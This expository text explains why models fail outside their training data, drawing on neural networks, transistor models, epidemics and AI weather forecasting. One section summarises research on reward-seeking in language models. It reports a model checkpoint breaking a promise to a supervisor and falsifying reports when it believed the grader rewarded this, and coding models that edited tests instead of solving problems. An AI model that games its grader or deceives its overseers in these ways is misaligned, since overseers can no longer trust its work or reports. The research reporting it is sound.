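Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, changed what the network has to predict. Suppose the data again run from −3 to 3 and the new input is 6. Their method treats 6 as the training point 3 plus a difference of 3, which also occurs within the data, for example between 0 and 3. Both parts are familiar, and only the combination is new. The network's prediction is a sum of products, in which one factor depends only on the training point *a* and the other only on the difference *d*. The function *x*²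 has this form:

(*a* + *d*)² = *a*² × 1 + 2*a* × *d* + 1 × *d*².

The sine function also has this product form, since sin(*a* + *d*) = sin *a* cos *d* + cos *a* sin *d*. Netanyahu and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the error on new inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the training error. The data must cover enough combinations of points and differences, and the true function must keep the product form both inside and outside the range of the data, which data from inside the range can't confirm.

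### Predictions that drift towards a constant

A ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines, so its outputs can become very large. But in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of networks that process images and text often moved towards a single constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which is the average of the training targets for squared error and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier. The average of *x*² between −3 and 3 is 3, so a network trained on that range that behaved this way would give about 3 at *x* = 6, whereas following the tangent from *x* = 3 would give 27.

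Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, with changes such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. They measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by training a separate classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. The result on Amazon reviews is weaker evidence because they kept only the new reviews that the model had classified wrongly, and a model tends to be less confident about those anyway.

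In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the later layers of a trained network respond strongly only to the few patterns of signals that training inputs produce. Signals from an unfamiliar image mostly don't match these patterns, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the output then depends mainly on the layers' fixed offsets. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

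The drift doesn't always happen. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals than normal images, and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but moved away from it when they had speckled noise. It gave higher ages for noisier images, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

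These findings are consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks, because the inputs are unfamiliar in different ways. Xu and colleagues consider inputs that grow ever larger in a fixed direction. A rotated digit has pixel values in the usual range but in an unusual arrangement, which is more like a change of direction. The function becomes straight in each direction, but the theorem doesn't determine how steep it is, and it may be nearly flat in an unusual direction. In a ReLU network with no limit on its internal signals, multiplying every pixel value by 1,000 should still produce very large outputs.

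Rocha and colleagues point to two features of such networks that limit growth. A classifier's outputs have to be probabilities, and many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in networks without it.

The drift can be useful if the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the classes are equally common, the average reward for naming any particular class is

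0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so the best constant guess favours abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, whose constant is just the class frequencies, almost never abstained. Transistor modellers also choose a safe continuation in advance, but their simulator always applies it outside the data, whereas the drift is only a tendency.

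### How input features decide the continuation

The sine function and its degree-9 polynomial approximation look alike between −π and π. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks with five layers of 256 hyperbolic-tangent units on one function or the other, then tested them between π and 3π. They also tested TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other time series, and a method that fits sparse polynomials. The table compares each continuation with both functions. The errors are averages, given as a percentage of the true function's average size.

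| Data from | Input | Model | Error against sine | Error against polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | *x* | Network | 156% | 101% |
| Sine | sin *x*, cos *x* | Network | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial | *x* | Network | 154% | 100.5% |
| Polynomial | *x* | Polynomial fit | over 9,999% | 0.0% |
| Sine | *x* | TimesFM | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial | *x* | TimesFM | 9.5% | 99.8% |

Beyond the training data, the two networks that received *x* behaved almost identically, and neither followed the function it was trained on. Hyperbolic tangents level off, which neither the sine nor the polynomial does. The errors of about 100 percent against the polynomial mean that the predictions were tiny compared with the polynomial's values.

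Without noise, the data were enough to distinguish the two functions, and the polynomial fit continued the polynomial exactly. The network was fitted to the same data but lacked a suitable functional form. TimesFM continued both datasets roughly as a sine, which was right for the sine data but badly wrong for the polynomial data.

Giving the network sin *x* and cos *x* solved the problem because adding 2π to *x* changes neither of them, so every test point has inputs like those of a point in the training data. One of the two inputs is also the correct output. The experiment shows that the choice of input features can determine how a network extrapolates, but this network did not learn the periodicity from its data.

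As with the planetary orbits, the right features aren't enough if the model can't extrapolate the transformed function. Aguilar and colleagues generated noisy values of *y* = *x*² for *x* between 1 and 2 and tested models on *x* between 2 and 10. On logarithmic scales *x*² is a straight line, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms had an error of 3.2 percent. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3 percent. It still had to extrapolate, since the training values of log *x* run from 0 to 0.69 and the test values go up to 2.30. Taking the logarithm of *y* alone, which suits an exponential function, gave the straight-line fit an error of over 9,999 percent.

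Designers can also put the right operation into the network itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest route through a set of linked points. A standard method repeatedly updates the distance to each point *u*:

new distance to *u* = the minimum, over neighbours *v*, of (distance to *v* + length of the link from *v* to *u*).

If the network has the minimum built in, its trained part only has to add two numbers, a linear task. If it sums the signals from neighbouring nodes instead, the trained part has to imitate the minimum, which is nonlinear. Xu and colleagues found that the version with the built-in minimum extrapolated much better to new kinds of graphs and link lengths. They saw a similar improvement in predicting how objects move under gravity when they supplied the inverse-square force as an input. The force follows from the masses and positions, so it added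 no new information, but it left the network a simpler function to fit.

The same approach can work for images. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, where the stains looked different. Its score was the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. The score was 0.754 with the original images and 0.984 after a correction based on how dyes absorb light, but just standardising the colours of each image gave 0.987. The model needed images that looked alike across hospitals, but the correction didn't have to be based on the physics of dyes.

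### A criterion based on structure

Rocha and colleagues propose that a model is exact outside its data only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This explains why the absolute value |*x*| is an exception to the failures on curved targets. It consists of two straight lines, which a ReLU network can represent exactly, so the network continues |*x*| with almost no error when the training interval contains the corner.

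The training data also have to be sufficient to determine the function's whole structure. A ReLU network with enough units could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data from three of the teeth would not determine where the other 47 are.

Part of a model can have the right structure while another part does not. Rocha and colleagues tested this on the function 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance from a central point. They built networks that calculate *r* from the two coordinates and use only *r*, so the direction can't affect the output. At new angles the networks' error was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 inside the data. At new distances it was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks that received both coordinates. Similarly, the physical equation in *PRISM-UDE*'s transistor model guarantees zero current at zero drain voltage, but the model's fitted mobility correction can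 still fail.

Tracing which outputs depend on a fitted part can help an engineer see where a model needs testing. But the criterion is stricter than most engineers need as a general standard for extrapolation. They usually want a small error over a limited range, and an approximation can provide that for some distance beyond its data. Applying the criterion also requires knowing the structure of the process, which the modeller is often still trying to find out.

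### Disagreement between random starts

Training usually begins from random weights, so repeating it with a different random seed gives a different network. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small ReLU networks on two inputs, 0 and 1, labelled 0 and 1. All the networks predicted both labels well, but their predictions between 0 and 1 varied widely. When they added a little random noise to the training inputs, which put some data between 0 and 1, the networks' predictions became much more alike.

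This suggests a simple check that is also relevant to deployed systems, which is to train several networks and distrust the predictions on which they disagree. But the check can miss errors because networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on sin(*x*² + *y*²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances up to 4. The function stays between −1 and 1, but the average error was more than 4, and the disagreement between the networks was only about a quarter of that error. On the 1/*r*² function, the ordinary networks' disagreement was only 9 percent of their error. In Aguilar and colleagues' experiment, the sine networks that received *x* alone were also consistently wrong, with errors that varied by only about 4 percentage points across three seeds.

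The position of the missing data probably explains much of the difference. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, the two training points don't constrain the output between them, so each network can change from 0 to 1 in a different place. At the edge of a well-covered range, the data determine the slope. Any ReLU network that closely fits *x*² up to 3 will have a slope near 6 there, so several such networks would all predict roughly 27 at *x* = 6.

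### What a modeller can know in advance

An engineer can often tell from the type of unit how a network will continue beyond its training data. ReLU networks continue in straight lines, hyperbolic tangent networks level off, and networks with units that multiply follow a polynomial. For a small ReLU network with one input, the engineer can also calculate the outer line from the weights and compare it with what is known about the target. The drift towards a constant in a large image classifier is harder to rely on, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when it will occur.

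Suppose an engineer fits a ReLU network to the polynomial in Maas's −1.4 V example, using only gate voltages from −1.0 to 0 V. At −1.0 V the current is 22.4 mA and the slope is 43.8 mA per volt. If the network continues in a straight line at that slope, the current reaches zero at about −1.5 V and −21 mA at −2.0 V, so the modelled transistor would conduct backwards. If the engineer instead fitted the network to measurements of a real transistor down to −2.5 V, where it is fully off, the last piece of the curve would be almost flat. Below −2.5 V, the network would extend that flat line and predict almost no current, which matches the transistor until it starts to break down.

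## Models that score alike in testing and differ in use

The shape of a simple network's output outside the training data often follows from its units, but a large network also has many weights that the data don't fix. Training the same network twice on the same data can therefore produce two different models. Developers usually test models on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used for fitting. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently in use, because the test gives no reason to choose one over another.

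Underspecification doesn't cause every failure in use. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a model trained on the photographs can come to rely on the ink. The doctor may have known something that the photograph doesn't show, so a model must use the marks to get the best held-out score. Every well-trained copy will then fail in the same way on photographs without ink. When the training procedure is underspecified, however, a model with the best score could also work well in use, but the procedure may return another one that doesn't. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked at how much copies of a model differ from each other, as well as how far their average score falls.

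### An epidemic with two unknown numbers

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters. One is β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and the other is *D*, the average number of days a person stays infectious. If *S* of the *N* people in a population are still susceptible, the number infected, *I*, changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = (β*S*/*N* − 1/*D*) × *I*.

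Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. The early case counts fix this difference but not the two numbers separately. The later course depends on *R* = β*D*, the number of people each infected person infects at the start. At the peak, the infected share of the population is

1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*.

The table shows four pairs of parameters that all give early growth of 0.1 per day.

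| *D* | β per day | *R* | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 days | 0.30 | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| 10 days | 0.20 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 3.0 | 30% |

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the same equations they fitted, so the model's form was exactly right. They fitted β and *D* by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. The fitting stopped once the growth rate was right, so the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*. Two fits that matched the early counts equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

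More data would help a little before the peak. Once 1 percent of people have caught the disease, growth slows to 0.094 per day in the first row of the table and 0.0985 in the last. Real case counts are noisy, though, so a difference this small is easy to miss.

In the earlier example *y* = *abx*, the data also fixed only a combination of two parameters, but this was harmless because every prediction depended on the same combination. Here the early cases depend on β − 1/*D* and the peak depends on β*D*, so the early cases don't determine the peak. Epidemiologists therefore use other kinds of evidence, such as measurements of the virus in patients, which help to fix *D*, and records of how often people meet, which help to fix β.

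### Copies that differ only by chance

Linear models can be underspecified too. A polygenic risk score predicts a medical trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so modellers usually keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from these groups. The scores did about equally well on held-out British people but varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the scores' performance on the two populations was only 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The standard way of choosing the variants did slightly better than the others on the British data and had no advantage elsewhere.

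The researchers also trained copies of the same neural network with different random choices. They made 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a common baseline for recognising objects in photographs, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million other images. The BiT copies shared that first stage of training and differed only in the final one. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points. Both models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

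| Test images | ResNet-50 | Spread | BiT | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A ResNet's held-out score gave little indication of how well it would do on the corrupted images. Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers for the same image. Two ResNets typically disagreed on 24.5 percent of held-out photographs of the kinds of object that appear in ObjectNet, and on 50.9 percent of the images in ObjectNet itself.

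The random seed matters, but it doesn't explain most of the failure. Pixelation cut the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies trained with different seeds differed from each other, so picking the best copy would recover little of the loss. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only some of the models that would pass the held-out test, and the full range of differences may be wider.

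Their medical results are less certain. They trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies' scores varied more than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, which by itself would increase the variation. After allowing for this, they calculated a 0.7 percent probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. Two of the copies also gave about equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras but differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

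Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions gave weaker evidence. D'Amour and colleagues compared the copies' accuracy within each of four groups of skin types. The variation between copies was hard to explain by chance in only one group, where chance alone would produce variation that large 3 percent of the time. At least one of four such tests would give a result that unlikely by luck about 11 percent of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

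The differences were easier to see in BERT, a language model from 2018. D'Amour and colleagues trained it five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the held-out test. The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to a sentence about a man and to one about a woman, and did the same for other occupations. Across the models, the correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others, and this was at most weakly related to their accuracy.

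A more recent experiment produced larger differences but is harder to interpret. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen language model 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, using the model's scores of its own answers as the reward. One version came to claim human-like feelings, another became a "Party loyalist" and a third produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project. Each run was also trained to maximise its own scores, so the experiment doesn't show that models with equal scores on the same test can differ this much.

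### The same choices in parameter extraction

Engineers who fit a transistor model also choose starting values, the order in which to find the parameters, and how much weight to give each error. Starting values and order affect the model's results outside its data only if several sets of parameters fit the data about equally well but give different results elsewhere. They don't affect a least-squares cubic, which has a single best fit, or the model *y* = *abx*, which gives the same results for any *a* and *b* with the same product.

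In BSIM3's formula for short transistors, characteristic lengths *l* of 0.05 and 0.04 micrometres (µm) fitted the same two threshold voltages but gave different predictions for a shorter transistor. An engineer who starts with *l* at 0.05 µm can match both measurements by adjusting the other parameters and has no reason to change *l*, so the starting value determines the prediction. The order of the steps can also determine it, because if the engineer first fixes the number that multiplies the whole expression, *l* has to take whatever value makes the formula fit.

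Weighting is different because it usually changes the fit as well. For example, no value of *k* in the model *y* = *kx* matches both *y* = 1 at *x* = 1 and *y* = 12 at *x* = 10. Least squares on the absolute errors gives *k* = 1.198, and least squares on the relative errors gives 1.082. At *x* = 100, the two fits predict about 120 and 108.

The engineer has better ways than a network's developer to find out which fitted model is right. The engineer can get a starting value for *l* from the oxide thickness and doping, and can check it by measuring a shorter transistor. A network's starting weights are random and correspond to nothing measurable. The engineer can also work out every pair of values that fits, because the transistor model has only two parameters. A network has millions, so its developer can only retrain it and compare a sample of the possible models. As the small networks showed,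 retrained copies can agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Two aims that earn the same reward

Many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores do not always show what a model is aiming at, meaning what its behaviour follows when conditions change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which worked as well as looking for the coin while the coin stayed there.

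In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues deal with a similar ambiguity in language models. A model can do what its users or developers want, or what it expects its grader to reward, which they call reward-seeking. Both earn high scores whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

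Researchers train the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that describe what the grader prefers. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may treat the statement as a test and act on what it thinks the tester wants. The documents also have to describe two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials that described only one party, the model often assumed that others liked the same things, so its behaviour didn't reveal whom it was trying to please.

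For a coding style such as double quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues make two copies of the model. The first copy learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and the second learns the reverse. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which the two copies use double quotation marks, the measure is

ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The formula compares odds because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 percent can't move much further. The styles were chosen to have no right answer, so that code quality wouldn't affect the choice.

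To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. They also accept a possible bias, that the documents about graders were more convincing than those about users. This would matter less when comparing stages of training, because every stage gets the same documents.

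### What changed during training

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. At each stage they trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, with the preferences in each pairing tried both ways round. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader over each of the other three grew from the early to the late stage. Results for pairings without the grader changed little, so the later models weren't just responding more strongly to all the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

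In a second experiment, finishing a task conflicted with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted finished tasks. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

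| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. This would make sense if it already expected its grader to reward finished tasks. The early model broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports gave a similar pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

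These results are strong evidence that the late model's honesty on such tasks depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments compared copies with equal scores, whereas here one model moved from one aim towards another during a single run.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models for comparison. It had rewarded them for passing coding tests, and they had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python problems, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's use of one coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and shifted Redwood's version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in Redwood's version. Højmark and colleagues didn't train Redwood's models, so these were a fairer check of the method than their own three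 versions.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning usually increases reward-seeking, because the evidence over time comes from one run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This negative result is hard to interpret because Olmo's training may not have produced any reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that it may miss reward-seeking in a new model.

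### How a trait can spread without a reward

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are mostly qualitative.

A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor *w* and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average level of a trait *s* then changes by

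Cov(*w*, *s*) / *w̄*,

where Cov is the covariance and *w̄* is the average factor. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones involve reasoning about the grader. The overall rate is 40 percent. If training doubles the odds of a correct answer, two thirds of the answers will be correct and the rate will rise to 47 percent, even though the grader never looked at the reasoning.

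The paper shows the same effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits became more common if they correlated with high reward and rarer if they correlated with low reward, although the reward didn't depend on them. A trait that never appears has no covariance with anything, so selection can't increase it. The equation gives the size of a change but doesn't explain why the trait correlated with success.

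If two behaviours earn exactly the same reward, selection on reward alone would leave their ratio unchanged. Gradient training can still favour one of them. Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, where A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0. Each answer's probability is proportional to e^θ, and training moves the θ values along the gradient of the average reward *r*. The θ of answer A then grows at the rate

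*p*ₐ × (1 − *r*),

where *p*ₐ is the current probability of A. The same formula applies to B, so whichever is already more common grows faster. If A starts at 20 percent and B at 10 percent, then by the time the model is right 99 percent of the time, A has reached about 92 percent and B has fallen below 7 percent. If B had started ahead, it would have won instead. The research group Geodesic discusses such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which looks at how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result.

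### Whether broader training data solve the problem

Training on broader data rules out some unwanted models. If the game's designers put the coin in different places, running to the right no longer earns the reward, and training will discourage it. BiT, which was trained on far more images than ResNet-50, correctly classified 55.5 percent of pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7 percent for ResNet-50, though BiT was also a larger network. But the BiT copies still differed from each other, and they differed more than the ResNets did on images with changed contrast.

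Variety can also change which of the remaining candidates wins. Extend the example with three answers to *n* different tasks. Each task has a habit that works only there, and one general strategy works on all of them. Every task strengthens the general strategy, but a habit grows stronger only on its own task. Since growth is also proportional to probability, the general strategy eventually dominates if

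*n* > *p*ₕ / *p*₉,

where *p*ₕ is the starting probability of each habit and *p*₉ that of the general strategy. If a habit starts at 10 percent and the general strategy at 0.1 percent, the general strategy needs more than 100 tasks to win. Dividing a fixed amount of training among more tasks doesn't change this threshold, because it slows both kinds of growth by the same factor.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model of reward-seeking with a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, and this threshold is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. The post offers this as a hypothesis about real training. Both toy models depend on the general strategy carrying over from one task to another, but a real model may learn separate versions of it for coding and conversation.

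Doing what users want is also a general strategy, so varied tasks alone don't favour reward-seeking over it. The grader's mistakes can, however. Suppose that doing what users want earns the reward on 95 percent of tasks, while pleasing the grader earns it on all of them. Adding more tasks of the same kind gives reward-seeking more chances to score higher. A more accurate grader would reduce that advantage, but even a perfect one would only make the two aims score equally. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible.

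The designers can't separate following the user from seeking reward by changing the training tasks. If they rewarded the model for following the user on tasks where the grader seemed to favour a different choice, a reward-seeking model that worked out what the grader actually rewarded would earn the reward too. Training penalises reward-seeking only when the model is wrong about its grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make such errors rarer. Their documents can separate the two aims because they change the model's beliefs without rewarding either choice. This works only if the model believes the documents, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether more capable models will.

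## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Learned weather models can be compared directly with models built on physical equations, because both forecast the same days and their forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. Learned models now often have better average scores. But heat, cold and wind records are broken every year, so the comparison also includes conditions more extreme than any in a learned model's training data.

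### How each model makes a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how the weather changes from one moment to the next. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has grid cells about 9 km wide. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than that, so HRES represents them with simplified formulas. Modellers tune some of the coefficients in these formulas to observations, so HRES, like BSIM3, is a physical model with fitted parts.

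FourCastNet, an early learned model, takes 20 atmospheric variables at every grid point and predicts their values six hours later:

*x*(*t* + 6 hours) = *M*(*x*(*t*), θ),

where *x* is the state of the atmosphere, *M* a neural network and θ its weights. Using each prediction as the next input extends the forecast to several days. The training data come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with an older version of its physical model. Learned models usually also take their starting conditions from a physical system. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore warns that if physical modelling deteriorated, the learned models' data would too.

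A local record is by definition outside the range of values the learned model was fitted to at that place. An example is a 40 °C August day where the highest August temperature in the training data is 38 °C. The physical equations apply the same way above 38 °C as below it. But the local record may still resemble weather in the training data, because one network covers the whole globe and 40 °C is common in other places.

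### Removing the strongest storms

A gray swan is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created gray swans by removing strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data for 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories. They then tested the retrained model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, about Category 5.

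The deletion also removed a quarter of the model's training data. To account for this, Sun and colleagues trained a control version with the same amount of data removed but every strong storm kept. They trained each version five times from different random weights and ran every forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

The control did about as well as the version trained on everything. Both underestimated the storms somewhat, but almost all their forecasts predicted that the pressure of Hurricane Lee (2023) would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for the full five days. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a Category 3 hurricane instead of a Category 5. Across all 20 storms, its typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa.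 A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

When the forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in its training data. This resembles the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found in image networks, but the forecasts moved towards the edge of the training data rather than its average.

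The test was severe because the model had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5. A model in ordinary use has trained on past Category 5 storms and would have to extrapolate only to a somewhat stronger one. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limitation, but they tested only FourCastNet because it needed little enough compute to train 25 times.

### What carried over from other places

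The reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds strengthen as its pressure falls. Storms in the middle latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts and can have low pressure with light winds. The training data therefore lacked the combination of low pressure and other variables found in a strong tropical cyclone, even though the pressure alone was within the fitted range.

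Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet on data with strong storms removed from only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in the region whose strong storms had been removed. They predicted that every storm would strengthen, and that the pressure in many would fall well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms matched the fully trained one. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, although its inputs indirectly reveal the location. The Atlantic result is less certain because it is based on only four test storms.

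Similar transfer seems to happen in real forecasts. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes later work by Sun and colleagues on Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Two newer learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because the training data contained similar rainstorms from other regions.

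A missing physical law doesn't explain FourCastNet's failure. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds in a tropical cyclone roughly satisfy

*V*²/*r* + *fV* = *g* × d*Z*/d*r*,

where *V* is the wind speed around the centre, *r* the distance from it, *f* a factor for the Earth's rotation, *g* gravity and *Z* the height of a surface of constant pressure. Within about 200 km of the centre, the fully trained version broke this balance about as badly as the version without strong storms, yet it forecast the storms far better. Adding the balance to the training, like the conservation penalty in the transistor network, might therefore not have replaced the missing storms.

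### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on real records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first released in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. A record was any temperature or wind speed on land beyond all ERA5 values for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate events, since one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points.

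Across all of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all of them at nearly every forecast length, and the difference was largest in the first few days. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, while HRES's errors stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data.

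The operational version of GraphCast had additional training on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020. It still did worse than HRES on that year's records, so a lack of similar training data can't be the only reason.

### How a good average hides rare errors

Zhang and colleagues' comparison for 2020 covers about 179 million combinations of place and time. Heat records are about 0.09 percent of them. Suppose a model's typical error is 2 °C on other occasions and 4 °C on heat records. Its overall root-mean-square error is

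√(0.9991 × 2² + 0.0009 × 4²) ≈ 2.003 °C.

Doubling the error on record-breaking events therefore raises the total error by only about 0.14 percent. A competing model that was 1 percent more accurate in all other cases would have a lower total error even if its errors on records were twice as large. The Compact Model Council did not rank transistor models by overall fit because of a less extreme form of this problem.

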